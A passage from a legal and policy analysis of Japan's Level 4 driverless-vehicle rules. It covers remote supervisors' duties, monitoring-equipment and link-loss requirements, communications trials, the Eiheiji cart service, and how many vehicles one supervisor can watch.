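The permit has no expiry date. The holder needs new permission for any change to the plan beyond minor details. The commission must keep the route and timetable on public display, partly so that other drivers can choose to avoid the service.

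### The supervisor's duties

Articles 75-21 to 75-24 attach the supervisor's duties to particular events.

| Event | What the supervisor must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in operation, supervisor at a control site | Monitor whether the remote-monitoring equipment is working, and end the operation at once if it is not | 75-21(1) |
| Operation ends on a road | Check whether any other duty has arisen | 75-21(2) |
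| Operation has ended and a police officer gives directions | Have the vehicle follow them | 75-22(1) |
| Operation has ended and an emergency vehicle is approaching or nearby | Keep the vehicle from obstructing it | 75-22(2) |
| Operation has ended and the vehicle appears to be illegally parked | Immediately arrange to park it properly or move it | 75-22(3) |
| Crash, supervisor at a control site | Call the nearest fire service, send the on-site responder and report to the police | 75-23(1) |
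| Crash, supervisor on board | Help the injured, prevent danger on the road and report to the police | 75-23(3) |
| Operation ends on a level crossing and nobody can drive the vehicle away | Immediately alert railway staff or the police, and arrange to move the vehicle off the crossing | 75-24, adapting 33(3) |
| Operation ends on an expressway lane or shoulder and nobody can drive the vehicle away | Show other drivers that the vehicle is stationary, and promptly arrange to move it off the carriageway | 75-24, adapting 75-11 |

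During normal running, the only duty the table lists for a remote supervisor is to monitor the equipment. None of these provisions requires the supervisor to look for hazards ahead or correct the vehicle's driving, and doing so routinely would make the supervisor a driver. Most of the other duties begin when the operation ends, and somebody then has to find out quickly what kind of place the vehicle has stopped in.

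With no driver to deal with illegal parking, the drafters made the supervisor responsible for checking for it. A vehicle that stops itself in sudden fog, for example, may end up where parking is forbidden. Japan's charge for abandoned vehicles cannot apply, because the law defines an abandoned vehicle as one whose driver has left it, and this one never had a driver. The supervisor must instead move the vehicle immediately.

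After a crash, the supervisor's duties depend on where they are. A supervisor on board must help the injured, just as a driver must. A remote supervisor cannot, so the Act instead requires them to call the fire service and send a responder, whose stated job is to deal with danger on the road. Until help arrives, the only people beside an injured person may be passengers or passers-by. The Kagoshima police suggest a permit condition under which the operator asks people in the vehicle to help with first aid and making the road safe. This is sensible but unreliable, since the passengers may be hurt or the vehicle may be empty.

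Delay is even more serious when a vehicle stops on a level crossing, so the police check that a remote supervisor has a telephone for calling the railway company, and that a vehicle with a supervisor on board carries flares. They also ask how staff would clear the crossing, whether by pushing the vehicle or calling a tow truck. On an expressway, where a driver would place a warning sign behind a broken-down car, a remotely supervised vehicle needs a sign fitted to its rear that the supervisor can switch on from the control site. A supervisor on board who has a suitable licence and can drive off at once need not take any of these steps.

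### An ambulance behind a moving vehicle

The duties towards police officers and emergency vehicles begin only after automated operation has ended, even though, under the amendment's reasoning, they are too difficult for an ADS alone. So it is not obvious who must act when an ambulance approaches a vehicle that is still driving itself.

The Kagoshima police explain that the Act's rules for vehicles, such as speed limits, still apply during specified automated operation, but its rules for drivers do not, because there is no driver. They do not explain how a moving vehicle should recognise an ambulance or an officer's hand signal. The arrangement makes most sense if the ADS reacts first, by pulling over or by making a safe stop that ends the operation, and the supervisor then deals with whatever the ADS cannot. An ADS that does not recognise the hand signal may still stop because an officer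 is standing in its path.

It would be hard to make the supervisor responsible for the first reaction to an ambulance. An ambulance travelling at 60 km/h covers 200 metres in 12 seconds, so the supervisor would already have to be watching the view behind the vehicle, and the police do not require a control site to display the camera pictures continuously. A supervisor with standing orders to watch for ambulances and stop the vehicle would also come close to operating it in response to traffic. The definition of specified automated operation is therefore a reason to leave the first reaction to the ADS, despite official doubts about its ability.

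A vehicle can also be stationary while still in operation. The police say that parking can happen either during an operation or after it, and the National Police Agency's study of remote support concerned vehicles stuck during operation. Suppose a vehicle is waiting behind a badly parked lorry in a narrow street, with the ADS still running, when an ambulance arrives behind it. On the wording of Article 75-22, the supervisor's duty to clear the way has not yet begun. Any sensible supervisor would end the operation and start making calls, but only a fault in the monitoring equipment obliges a remote supervisor to end an operation.

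An applicant could close this gap by committing, in the operation plan, to end the operation whenever a stationary vehicle is blocking an emergency vehicle. The permit holder would then have to keep that commitment. This should not turn the supervisor into a driver, because the vehicle is already stationary and the supervisor would not be braking for a hazard. A commission has reason to ask for this commitment under the fourth criterion, which covers obstruction while the service is running as well as afterwards.

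### How quickly people must arrive

The Act sets no time limit for reaching a stopped vehicle, and officials judge whether the planned response is quick enough for each route.

For crashes, the Kagoshima police tell officials to check, for example by investigating travel times, that a responder can get from the standby base to any point on the route in a reasonable time. The test therefore depends on the longest journey rather than the average. On a 6 km route where a responder averages 20 km/h, the furthest point is 18 minutes from a base at one end and nine minutes from a base in the middle. An applicant could therefore halve its longest response time by moving the base, without employing anyone else.

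Officials also consider what happens on the road in the meantime. The police are particularly concerned about busy roads where wreckage or spilled loads might lie for a long time. If a stopped vehicle blocks the only lane for *t* minutes, and *f* vehicles a minute would normally pass, it holds up roughly

*ft*

vehicles. With an invented wait of 15 minutes, that is 150 vehicles on a road that carries ten a minute, but only 15 on a lane that carries one. The operation plan has to describe this effect, and an applicant may argue that traffic is so light that a stationary vehicle will be in nobody's way until staff arrive. A rural service can therefore justify a slower response than a city service could.

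Leaving response times flexible suits Japan because its early services differ widely, but without a fixed limit, two commissions could accept very different waits on similar roads. It also makes a failure to respond in time harder to prove. If a responder takes 25 minutes, a commission can compare that with the travel time in the plan, but the Act sets no time limit that an injured pedestrian could cite.

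Response time also matters for permit duties that do not involve a crash. If the plan is for staff to drive out and move a vehicle that is blocking an ambulance, officials check where the base is, how many people work there, what instructions they have and how the supervisor will contact them. Even if a van can cross town in five minutes, that may be too long for an ambulance to wait. Officials could reasonably ask whether the vehicle can stop where others can get past, as well as how soon someone can reach it.

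The Kagoshima police discuss delay mostly as an obstruction to traffic and say little about the risk of another vehicle hitting the stationary one, although both problems grow with the wait. The technical approval does not appear to depend on a quick response, since it requires the ADS to be able to stop the vehicle safely by itself. The company can still lose its permit over a slow response, because the commission must also be satisfied that the third and fourth criteria are met.

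### Driving the vehicle from the control site

Sending someone to a stopped vehicle is slow, so an operator may prefer to move it remotely. The Kagoshima police allow for this. In their example, a supervisor uses a remote-driving system to reposition a badly parked vehicle, and officials check that the control site has the necessary equipment.

The specified automated operation has ended by then, so the supervisor is driving in the ordinary legal sense, which the permit does not cover. If the remote driving could significantly affect other traffic, the operator also needs a road-use permit from the local police station chief under Article 77. The same person can therefore supervise a vehicle at 10:00 and drive it remotely at 10:05, under different permissions and with different duties.

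Japan thus settles a point that the UK pilot guidance leaves unclear. However, an operator that relies on remote driving still needs another way to reach the vehicle, because the fault that ended the operation may have been in the remote-driving link.

### Orders, suspension and revocation

Police can inspect the control site, examine records and question staff. If the permit holder or anyone working for it breaks the law in running the service, the commission can order the permit holder to fix the problem and to stop operating until it has. The commission can also suspend the permit for up to six months or revoke it. A company can therefore lose its permit because a supervisor failed to act, even if the supervisor works for a contractor.

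The commission normally starts with an order. Under the Osaka Prefectural Police (大阪府警察) standards, *特定自動運行の許可の取消し、許可の効力の停止の基準*, it usually suspends or revokes a permit only if the holder disobeys the order. It can skip this step in some cases, for example if a company repeats serious violations within a short time, ignores warnings, or breaks the law in a way that has grave consequences for road safety. A single late response to a parked vehicle would probably lead to an order. Revocation bars the company, and the directors who were in office at the time of the violation, from holding a permit anywhere in Japan for five years.

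These procedures take time because the company has a right to be heard first. After a crash or a violation, the chief of the local police station can provisionally suspend the permit if the danger is urgent. The suspension ends 30 days after the crash or violation, regardless of when it was imposed, and the company must get a chance to explain itself within five days of the decision.

The Kagoshima police instruct station chiefs to suspend the permit whenever the vehicle's behaviour seems to have caused a crash. They reason that an approved ADS should not cause crashes, so one that appears to have done so has probably broken a rule or developed a fault, and may do the same again. If another driver runs into the back of a vehicle waiting at a red light, the chief may not suspend the permit. Where the cause is unclear, the police prefer to advise the company to stop the service until it has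 found the cause and acted to prevent a repeat, and the commission may make this a condition of the permit.

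## Japan's rules on remote-monitoring equipment and loss of the link

Article 75-20(1) of Japan's Road Traffic Act lets the permit holder choose between a supervisor on board and one at a control site with remote-monitoring equipment. A remote supervisor can see the street, hear sirens and talk to passengers only through a communications link, so the remote option has equipment standards and a rule for when the link fails.

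That rule, Article 75-21(1), applies only to remote supervisors. Consider two identical buses running in a town, one with a supervisor on board and the other supervised remotely, where neither ADS needs the mobile network to drive. If the network fails, only the remotely supervised bus must stop.

### What the equipment must do

Article 9-29 of the Act's enforcement ordinance sets seven requirements, which apply while the vehicle is in operation and after an operation has ended on a road. The Kagoshima police explain how officials should apply them, and the National Police Agency's guide for applicants, *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024), gives much the same explanation.

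| The equipment must | How officials apply this |
|---|---|
| Receive clear video and sound from all around the vehicle and from the cabin, and the vehicle's position, constantly and immediately | Clear enough for the supervisor to carry out their legal duties |
| Show the video and position | A projector and screen will do |
| Play the sound | Earphones will do |
| Let the supervisor talk with people inside and outside the vehicle | Wired or wireless |
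| Alert the supervisor immediately if reception or speech stops working normally | Covers a lost signal, serious delay, and a loss of clarity |
| Record the video, sound, position, conversations and alerts | Covers what the control site's equipment sent and received, not what the vehicle's cameras captured |
| Have cyber-security protection | Anti-virus software, updates, a firewall and, for companies, a written security policy |

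The police give no minimum resolution or frame rate. How clear the picture must be depends on what the supervisor has to use it for. Someone checking whether a stationary bus is illegally parked needs less detail than someone judging whether a cyclist is about to swerve.

The records let officials check later whether the supervisor could see and hear what was happening. The law sets no period for keeping them, so officials either advise the company on one or make it a permit condition. If a bus hits a cyclist during a 20-second loss of signal, the control site's record will have a gap at the time of the collision. The record can show that the supervisor saw nothing, but investigators would need the vehicle's own recordings to find out what happened.

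### Received but not necessarily displayed

The equipment must receive pictures and sound constantly, but the Kagoshima police point out that it doesn't have to display or play them constantly. A control site can therefore leave a bus's pictures off the screen while the bus runs normally, as long as the supervisor can bring them up when needed.

Article 75-21(1) requires the supervisor to watch the equipment, not the road, and to end the operation at once if the equipment fails. The supervisor can mostly rely on the alert to detect failures, but Article 9-29 requires an alert only for faults in reception and speech. The supervisor may therefore have to notice a failed display or loudspeaker without one.

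The supervisor must therefore stay close enough to notice an alert or a blank screen, which rules out leaving the room but probably allows filling in a form at the desk. The UK Law Commissions similarly distinguished being receptive to an alert from monitoring the road.

A company may exceed this minimum and keep every camera on screen all day, as long as it does not expect its supervisors to brake for hazards, which would give them a driver's role.

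### A one-second threshold, step by step

Applicants must state how much delay will trigger the alert. Officials decide whether that setting is suitable, again based on whether the supervisor could still carry out their duties with the information that arrives. Neither the notice nor the guide gives a figure for the delay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an applicant proposes an alert when the video has been more than one second late for two seconds in a row, so that a brief delay does not stop the service. A bus is travelling at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. The supervisor takes three seconds to read the alert and press the stop control, and the command takes one second to arrive. The bus then brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, because passengers may be standing.

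| Event | Seconds since the delay passed the threshold | Metres travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Video becomes more than one second late | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment alerts the supervisor | 2 | 11 |
| Supervisor presses the stop control | 5 | 28 |
| Command reaches the bus and braking begins | 6 | 33 |
| Bus is stationary | about 10 | 44 |

The ADS drives throughout, including during the stop. Once the bus has stopped, the supervisor must check whether any other duty has arisen, such as clearing the way for an ambulance or moving the bus off a level crossing. A slow link can still help with this check, because video that is two seconds late can show that the bus has stopped across a junction, and position data can show that it is on a level crossing.

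A loose threshold may leave the supervisor with pictures too poor to use, while a strict one stops the bus more often. A bus making 16 trips a day on a 6 km route covers 96 km. If the link crosses the threshold once every 50 km, the bus makes about two unplanned stops a day, and a member of staff may need to drive out to each one. The permit criteria also limit obstruction to traffic, so an applicant cannot solve the problem just by making the alert more sensitive.

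The Kagoshima police do not discuss what should happen if the alert sounds while the bus is on a level crossing, where stopping "at once" would be dangerous. Under the Act, an ADS should stop the vehicle "in a safe manner" when it develops a fault. A sensible design would treat the supervisor's command the same way and clear the tracks before stopping.

### When the stop command cannot get through

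In the example, the link was slow but still worked. A stop command uses far less data than video, so it will often get through on a connection too poor for video. If the connection fails completely, the supervisor's stop control will not work.

Article 9-29 does not require a channel for the stop command. Under Article 75-21(1), officials check that the stop control is within easy reach and that the supervisor can end the operation immediately. For the second check, they should ask how the company would end the operation without a signal. The company might send commands over a different mobile network from the video, or the vehicle could stop by itself if it receives no regular signal from the control site for a few seconds.

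The second design is safer because it needs neither a working link nor an attentive supervisor, but it is not clear that the law requires it. An ADS must stop the vehicle outside its operating conditions, so it has to react to a lost link if those conditions include a working one. Otherwise, nothing in the definition of specified automated operation requires the ADS to react, and the bus could keep driving when the supervisor, who is legally required to stop it, is unable to.

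After the vehicle stops, the supervisor still has to check what has happened, but has only the last position the equipment received. The supervisor also needs a connection to switch on the rear warning sign on an expressway, so a well-designed vehicle would switch it on automatically after losing the link. Otherwise, the supervisor can only send someone to look for the vehicle, or telephone the police and ask them to.

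A network failure can also affect every vehicle a company runs. The communications ministry's July 2025 slides, *自動運転に係る情報通信インフラの取組について*, describe mobile-network links as "best effort", with no guaranteed speed or delay, and as vulnerable to carrier outages. During such an outage, the link-loss rule would require a whole fleet to stop at the same moment, much as the robotaxis did in Wuhan.

### Who can be a supervisor

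Under Article 9-28 of the ordinance, a supervisor must not have lost the sight in both eyes or the hearing in both ears, must be able to use the equipment that the operation plan calls for, and must have no other difficulty that would interfere with their duties. The Kagoshima police suggest checking that a supervisor who will operate remote-monitoring equipment has full use of their arms.

Under the last of these requirements, supervisors who will drive the vehicle after an operation ends must hold a driving licence suited to the vehicle's type and use. A supervisor who will reposition the vehicle from the control site should need one too.

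*Rulemaking developments for Level 4 autonomous driving*, a Japanese lawyer's December 2022 article for the Legal 500, argued that supervisors should know some traffic law even without a licence, because they have to deal with matters such as illegal parking. The rule was still a draft at the time, and the final rules leave this to the compulsory training.

The National Police Agency's guide lists nine sets of procedures that the training must cover. Two of them, monitoring the equipment and ending the operation, apply while the vehicle is still in operation. The other seven, such as helping the injured or warning railway staff, apply after operation ends. The list does not include spotting hazards on the road ahead, although the training must also cover any other skills the work requires. Officials can ask the company to keep training records, or make this a permit condition, so that they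 can later check that the training took place.

### Preventing collisions or dealing with what follows

Japan may require the link either to let the supervisor prevent collisions or to let them carry out the duties that arise after a stop or a crash.

Some of the rules seem to fit the reading that remote monitoring is meant to prevent collisions. An operator who only had to deal with a bus after it stopped wouldn't need live video of the traffic on all sides while it was moving, because the equipment could open the link then. The duty to end the operation at once if the link is lost also suggests that lawmakers thought a vehicle was unsafe without someone able to see it.

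But under that reading it is hard to explain why the screen is allowed to be blank, since a person who has to prevent collisions must be watching the road. Even a supervisor who was watching would usually be too late. With a one-second video delay, a 1.5-second reaction time and another second for the command to take effect, a bus at 20 km/h travels 19 metres before it starts to brake. If the ADS braked immediately at the same gentle rate, it could stop the bus in about ten metres.

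The rules for supervisors on board also suggest that the law does not rely on supervisors to prevent collisions. These supervisors have no duty to watch the road, and nothing in Article 75-20 requires them to sit within reach of a brake. If the law relied on supervisors to prevent collisions, it would surely impose both requirements on a supervisor who is in the vehicle.

Japan has separate arrangements for vehicles that rely on a remote person to drive safely. The transport ministry (国土交通省)'s *遠隔型自動運転システム等を搭載した自動車の基準緩和認定要領* sets out how such vehicles can be exempted from standards written for a driver on board. It refers to a "remote driver's seat" from which a driver monitors the vehicle and operates it when necessary.

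The reading based on later duties can also explain the constant video. Crashes happen without warning, and a link opened only afterwards might not work when the supervisor needed to find out who was hurt. Constant reception shows that the link works and creates the record officials want. The other equipment also fits this reading. A microphone can pick up a siren, the cabin camera can show an injured passenger, and the supervisor can use the intercom to talk to a police officer standing beside the vehicle.

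This reading has a weakness, because stopping the vehicle does not restore the link. Stopping may even create new duties, such as moving a badly parked bus, when the supervisor is least able to perform them. Still, staff can find a stopped vehicle near its last known position, whereas one that kept driving could crash several kilometres away without anyone at the control site knowing. On balance, the link exists so that someone can take over a driver's other duties, and the vehicle must stop when nobody can.

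The link can still help limit harm after a crash, but the rules do not depend on the supervisor anticipating one.

### Government trials of the link

It is hard to receive all this video constantly in the mountain valleys, snowy towns and similar places where many Japanese services run. The communications ministry (総務省) paid for trials at seven sites in the fiscal year that began in April 2024 and at nine the following year, according to its *「地域社会DX推進パッケージ事業 レベル４自動運転移動サービスの社会実装促進に向けた通信システムの信頼性確保等に関するモデル集 第2版」について*.

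If a bus loses its signal in a tunnel, the supervisor must end the operation, but the command may not reach the bus, and a tunnel is a bad place to stop. In Kamishihoro, Hokkaido, the town and two companies, BOLDLY and SoftBank, planned to transmit a signal into a mountain tunnel from a satellite-linked base station at its entrance. The trial outline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *トンネル内のレベル４自動運転実現に向けた電波環境整備の実証*, set targets of 3.5 megabits per second from the bus and 0.5 megabits per second to it.

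Mitsubishi Research Institute's *令和８年度 総務省 地域社会DX推進パッケージ事業 自動運転レベル４検証タイプ* (2026), a briefing for applicants to a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications programme, summarises what the 2025 trials found. Teams covered dead zones a few hundred metres long with signal repeaters or with Wi-Fi and special antennas, which was cheaper and quicker than building new base stations. They also made connections more stable by sending less video data when the signal weakened, and by predicting signal quality so that the vehicle could switch networks in time.

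Reducing the video data complies with the link-loss rule as long as the picture remains good enough for the supervisor's duties, because the equipment still legally counts as working normally. Switching off the cabin sound to save capacity would not comply, because Article 9-29 requires the sound.

Another 2025 trial used a cloud service to send vehicles the position and direction of emergency vehicles. This could warn a bus that is still moving about an approaching ambulance before the ambulance comes into view. The trial showed that the information could be delivered, but getting the ADS to act on it was left for later work.

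The trials produced no common standard for video quality, and each team set its own. Mitsubishi Research Institute reports that the lack of a shared standard pushed teams to aim for high quality all the time, which raised costs and was hard to achieve on real networks. It wants the 2026 teams to work out when a vehicle with a poor connection may continue, what minimum information the supervisor must have, and when the vehicle should make a safe stop, and to test how vehicles should respond when a carrier's network fails. An applicant has to settle these matters when choosing an alert threshold and planning for a lost stop command. Three years after the permit came into force, companies were still working them out separately.

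The 2026 programme also covers dead zones several kilometres long and sudden drops in connection quality, for example near a crowded stadium or in a disaster. Its safety rules call for precautions such as a test driver in the driver's seat. The trials can therefore test how well the link performs, but not how a remote supervisor copes when nobody on board can take over. They were due to run until mid-December 2026, with reports due by the end of January 2027.

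## Eiheiji and later Japanese services: how many vehicles one person watches

In Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, one person at a control site looks after up to three driverless carts with no staff on board, according to the town's slides, *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (永平寺町, 2023). The service was the first to get Japan's Level 4 permit. One person was already in charge of three carts there when the law still treated that person as their driver, so the number of vehicles stayed the same even though the job's legal status changed greatly.

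### From remote driver to supervisor

The carts run on about 2 km of a former railway line near Eiheiji temple, now a path for pedestrians and cyclists. AIST, a national research institute, made them by adding an ADS to Yamaha electric carts. They follow a guide wire buried in the path, use radio tags to help control their speed, and travel at up to 12 km/h. The route has no traffic lights.

According to *基準緩和認定実例*, the transport ministry's record of the exemptions it granted, the ministry allowed one remote driver to run two carts in February 2020 and raised the number to three in November. The pandemic interrupted the two-cart trial. A trial passenger service began on 22 December 2020 at Level 2, which means a human still had to supervise the driving. An attendant rode in the rear seat to look after safety inside the cart but was not a driver, according to the ministry's outline of the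 trial.

Officials treated the remote desk as a driver's seat, so vehicle standards applied to it. They had to exempt it from some of these, such as those for ventilation and crash protection, because it was in a room where nothing could hit it. The remote driver had the starting control and pictures from four cameras outside the cart and one inside.

On 5 March 2021 the ministry approved the ADS at Level 3, and full service began on 25 March. According to the ministry's *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可*, the remote driver no longer had to watch the surroundings of three carts constantly. But a Level 3 driver must respond when the ADS issues a request to intervene, and two simultaneous requests would have left one cart waiting.

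The Level 4 approval followed on 30 March 2023. The ADS could now stop the cart safely by itself after a fault or a sudden change in the weather. No operator was needed in the cart or at a remote location, according to METI's *Automated Driving Vehicle Approved as Automated Operation Level 4 System* (2023). Machizukuri ZEN Connect, which runs the service for the town, received its permit from the Fukui public safety commission on 11 May. METI's *Automated Driving Mobility Services Configured with a Level 4 System Start* (2023) records that the first carts ran on 21 May and that the full service was due to start a week later.

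| Service began | Level | Remote person's legal role | Main task while the carts run |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2 | Driver of three carts | Watch the surroundings and operate the carts when necessary |
| March 2021 | 3 | Driver of three carts | Respond when the ADS asks for help |
| May 2023 | 4 | Supervisor of up to three carts | Check that the monitoring equipment works |

The operating conditions hardly changed between the last two stages. METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023) lists the same stretch of path, speed limit, guide wire and weather restrictions as the Level 3 approval. But in 2021 a person had to respond when the ADS reached its limits, whereas since 2023 the ADS itself has had to bring the cart to a stop.

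Both lists also require that no emergency vehicle be on the route. This helps with a gap in the Road Traffic Act, under which the supervisor's duty to clear the way for an ambulance starts only when automated operation ends. If an ambulance enters the path at Eiheiji, the cart is outside its operating conditions, so the ADS should stop it and end automated operation, which starts the supervisor's duty. This works only if the ADS detects the ambulance. It would also be hard to copy in a city, where a bus might have to end automated operation several times a day for passing emergency vehicles.

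### Three carts, one supervisor

The Eiheiji permit covered four carts, three for use and one spare, so one supervisor looks after every cart that normally runs. The one-to-three ratio therefore does not show whether one person could supervise four or more.

The service also runs only on weekends and public holidays, from 10 am to 3 pm in the original timetable. By April 2024 it had carried 1,348 people, mostly tourists, according to Arab News' *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024). At 100 yen for an adult, those passengers paid at most 134,800 yen, and an official of the operating company said that fares fell far short of covering its costs. One remote supervisor costs less than three drivers, but somebody still has to be on duty for a handful of passengers. An operator can spread that cost only by running more vehicles per supervisor, which Eiheiji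 has little reason to do.

In mid-2024 the carts could not cross intersections at Level 4, for technical and legal reasons. A town official suggested letting the remote supervisor decide when a cart may cross. This would add a driving judgement to the supervisor's role, similar to the question about the school bus in Austin. If the supervisor wrongly judged the road to be clear, the ADS would have to detect any approaching car on its own.

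It would also take up the supervisor's time. If a ten-minute trip included four crossings that each needed 30 seconds of attention, three carts making back-to-back trips would take up 36 minutes of every hour, and five would take up all 60. A rule that gave supervisors this decision could therefore allow fewer carts than the equipment check does.

### The parked bicycle

On 29 October 2023 a cart carrying four passengers hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and nobody was hurt. According to The Japan Times (2023), the town's accident report found that the cart's camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, although its other sensor unit had detected it.

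The town suspended the service and improved the carts' visual recognition. The carts ran again five months later, in March 2024, but the service lost only some autumn weekends because it would have closed for winter until the end of February anyway. The reported fix changed the ADS, not the supervisor's work or the number of carts per person. This fits the Level 4 approval, which makes the ADS responsible for avoiding a parked bicycle.

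The Japan Times' account does not mention what the supervisor saw or did, but a watching supervisor might have prevented the contact. With the total delay of 3.5 seconds assumed earlier for a bus, a cart at 4 km/h travels about 4 metres before braking, then stops almost at once. If the bicycle was visible from further away, there was time to press the stop control. However, the supervisor may have been watching the other two carts, or none of them.

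A research group of the International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences, a Japanese foundation, examined the legal questions in the case. Imai (2025), in *A Society Coexisting with Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether a remote supervisor who recognises a bicycle in the cart's path must stop the cart. Article 75-21 contains no such duty. Imai set out three duties that lawmakers could add.

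One task is to monitor how the ADS is working, as well as the monitoring equipment. Software could do much of this by alerting the supervisor when something is wrong, so it would add little to the supervisor's workload.

Another possible duty is to intervene when remote monitoring reveals a danger, as with the bicycle. This would be the biggest change, because a company would have to expect its supervisors to react to traffic, which makes a person a driver under the Kagoshima police's interpretation. It would also be hard to reconcile with having one person supervise three carts, since nobody can watch three sets of cameras with a driver's attention. A narrower duty to press the button if a supervisor happens to see a danger would avoid both problems, but it would prevent very few accidents because supervisors would not have to look.

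Imai's remaining suggestion is to require the supervisor to collect information that the ADS and cameras cannot sense, such as a tsunami warning after a distant earthquake, and to stop the service in response. This seems the most useful of the three suggestions because one message can protect a whole fleet, the supervisor has minutes to act, and the work hardly grows with the number of vehicles. Imai left all three for further study.

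Imai argued that a remote person could start and stop a Level 4 vehicle without changing its level, since the engineering definition of Level 4 is about the driving task. But both actions directly control how the vehicle moves, so a court might treat the person as a driver outside the vehicle. The legal scholars Imai consulted thought this possible and left it for future study. The answer matters to operators because they might give a supervisor the routine job of releasing each vehicle from each stop.

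### Faster vehicles and ordinary streets

Naritomi's police slides give two examples of driverless services: Eiheiji and Haneda Innovation City, a development beside Tokyo's Haneda airport. Matsuyama got Japan's first Level 4 bus on a regular route in December 2024, according to *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025), a report by the transport ministry's working group on automated driving.

With the supervisor on board, one person watches one vehicle, so the operator saves no labour. The operator may still benefit, because Japan is short of drivers and not every supervisor needs a licence. It can also start under a permit with an on-board supervisor and move the job to a control site later, once the link and the procedures have proved reliable.

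Fukui, the prefectural capital, is planning a service closer to an ordinary town bus. The city's *ふくい自動運転導入プロジェクト* describes a 16-passenger minibus that drives itself at up to 40 km/h on a 6.1 km loop from the main railway station. A trial with five trips a day was due to run from 31 October to 27 November 2026. The city has no permit yet but is aiming for Level 4 in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. The trial uses a single minibus, so the number of vehicles per supervisor will not matter until the city buys more.

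Speed determines whether a remote supervisor could act as even an informal backup to the ADS. With the same assumed delays and gentle braking, a supervisor would need about 15 metres to stop an Eiheiji cart at its top speed of 12 km/h, and about 80 metres to stop the minibus at 40 km/h. Someone watching the carts might occasionally prevent a collision, but on a city street most hazards that the ADS missed would be much closer than 80 metres when they appeared.

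There is little accident data from which to judge such services. *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介*, a transport ministry briefing for local organisers, counts one incident linked to automated functions in the ministry's trial programmes in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. The ministry attributed the rise to the growing number of trials. The count leaves out the distance driven, so it cannot show whether the vehicles became safer. The briefing's examples include property damage after drivers looked away or trusted the system too much while switching between automated and manual driving, so having a person in the vehicle evidently does not ensure that the person is paying attention.

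### Safety staff under the passenger-service rules

Bus, taxi and freight companies that use driverless vehicles have staffing duties under transport business law as well as the Road Traffic Act. The transport ministry adapted the business rules in March 2023, and they now require these companies to appoint safety staff, called *tokutei jidō unkō hoan'in* (特定自動運行保安員). These staff can ride in the vehicle or, if it has the necessary equipment, work remotely.

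The ministry started from the principle that transport should be as safe as it would be with a driver. Its working group explained that drivers do more than operate the controls, and that safety staff take over their other duties, such as looking after passengers after an accident. This is the clearest official description in either country of remote work as an accountable service. Safety staff are needed because someone has to do these jobs, even if the ADS never makes a mistake.

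In its outline of the amendments, *道路運送法施行規則等の一部を改正する省令等について* (2023), the ministry lists what companies must do:

- always have enough safety staff appointed to run the business;
- hold a roll call for them, hear how the ADS is set up, and give safety instructions;
- make sure they report drink, illness or anything else that could stop them working safely;
- train and supervise them.

Much of this comes from the rules for professional drivers. The company must report to the minister if a safety worker falls ill and the vehicle cannot continue its journey, since illness in a control room can strand passengers many kilometres away.

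Eiheiji runs under a different registration, which lets municipalities and similar bodies carry paying passengers in private vehicles. The amendments also cover those services and require a safety worker, either on board or remote. The same employee could presumably be both supervisor and safety worker, since both jobs need much the same cameras and can be done from the same desk.

But the two jobs may limit fleet size differently. With software alerts, one person can check the links to ten buses with little effort, but that person can talk to only one frightened passenger at a time. "Enough" staff under the passenger rules may therefore mean more people than the equipment check alone would need. Both that word and the permit criteria leave room for judgement.

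### When a second vehicle needs help

A simple calculation shows how quickly one person's vehicles begin to compete for attention. Suppose each vehicle needs its supervisor for 5 minutes an hour, at times unrelated to the others' needs. This figure is assumed, and no Japanese operator supplied it. At any moment a given vehicle needs help with probability *p* = 5/60, or about 8.3%. If one of *n* vehicles calls, the chance that at least one of the others also needs help is

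1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Vehicles per supervisor | Help needed per hour | Chance that another vehicle also needs help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 minutes | 16% |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 54% |
| 20 | 100 minutes | 81% |

With three vehicles, about one call in six overlaps with another. With 20 (the last row), overlaps are normal, and one supervisor could not keep up because each hour would bring 100 minutes of work. The queue of waiting vehicles would keep growing. The 81% figure leaves out vehicles still waiting from earlier, so it is an underestimate for a lone supervisor.

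This estimate depends on each vehicle needing 5 minutes of help an hour. If better software cut that to 1 minute, the chance of an overlap with 20 vehicles would fall to 27%. A regulator that approved a ratio of one to 20 on this basis would want to see records of how often vehicles called for help and how long each call took, and to check them again after the service moved to busier streets.

The number of vehicles per person is also a poor guide to waiting when supervisors work as a team. If three supervisors share 18 vehicles, each has six on average, but a caller has to wait only if at least three of the other 17 vehicles need help at the same time. The chance of that is about 16%, the same as for a lone supervisor with three vehicles, and the team uses half as many people per vehicle. A rule that fixed the ratio at one to three would rule out this arrangement without making anyone's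 wait shorter than at Eiheiji.

Sharing makes it harder to tell who was responsible, since each of the three may assume another is dealing with a call. A company could solve this by assigning every call to a named person and recording the time.

The calculation does not measure how dangerous it is for two vehicles to need help at once. A sensible supervisor would leave a cart waiting on the path at Eiheiji, which is mostly a nuisance, to deal with a bus waiting on a level crossing, which is an emergency. Vehicles also do not always need help independently of one another. A ratio that works well on ordinary days could fail badly when heavy snow or a network failure stops every vehicle at once.

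### Robotaxis and shared control rooms

Companies have the strongest reason to assign more vehicles to each supervisor when they run robotaxis. People in Japan are beginning to use robotaxis, but how responsibility is divided after an accident remains unclear, according to *レベル４自動運転車の安全な普及のためのガイドライン*, guidelines that the International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences issued in 2026.

The transport ministry's working group expected a taxi company and a technology company to run such services together, with the technology company holding the Level 4 permit and the taxi company holding the taxi licence. Under the 2023 rules, a contractor could handle only "routine tasks", such as opening doors and the first response to an accident, and it was unclear what else counted. On 31 March 2025, the ministry issued criteria for contracting out a service's management. The contractor must be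 the permit holder or a company named in its operation plan, and must be able to run the service as safely as the taxi company.

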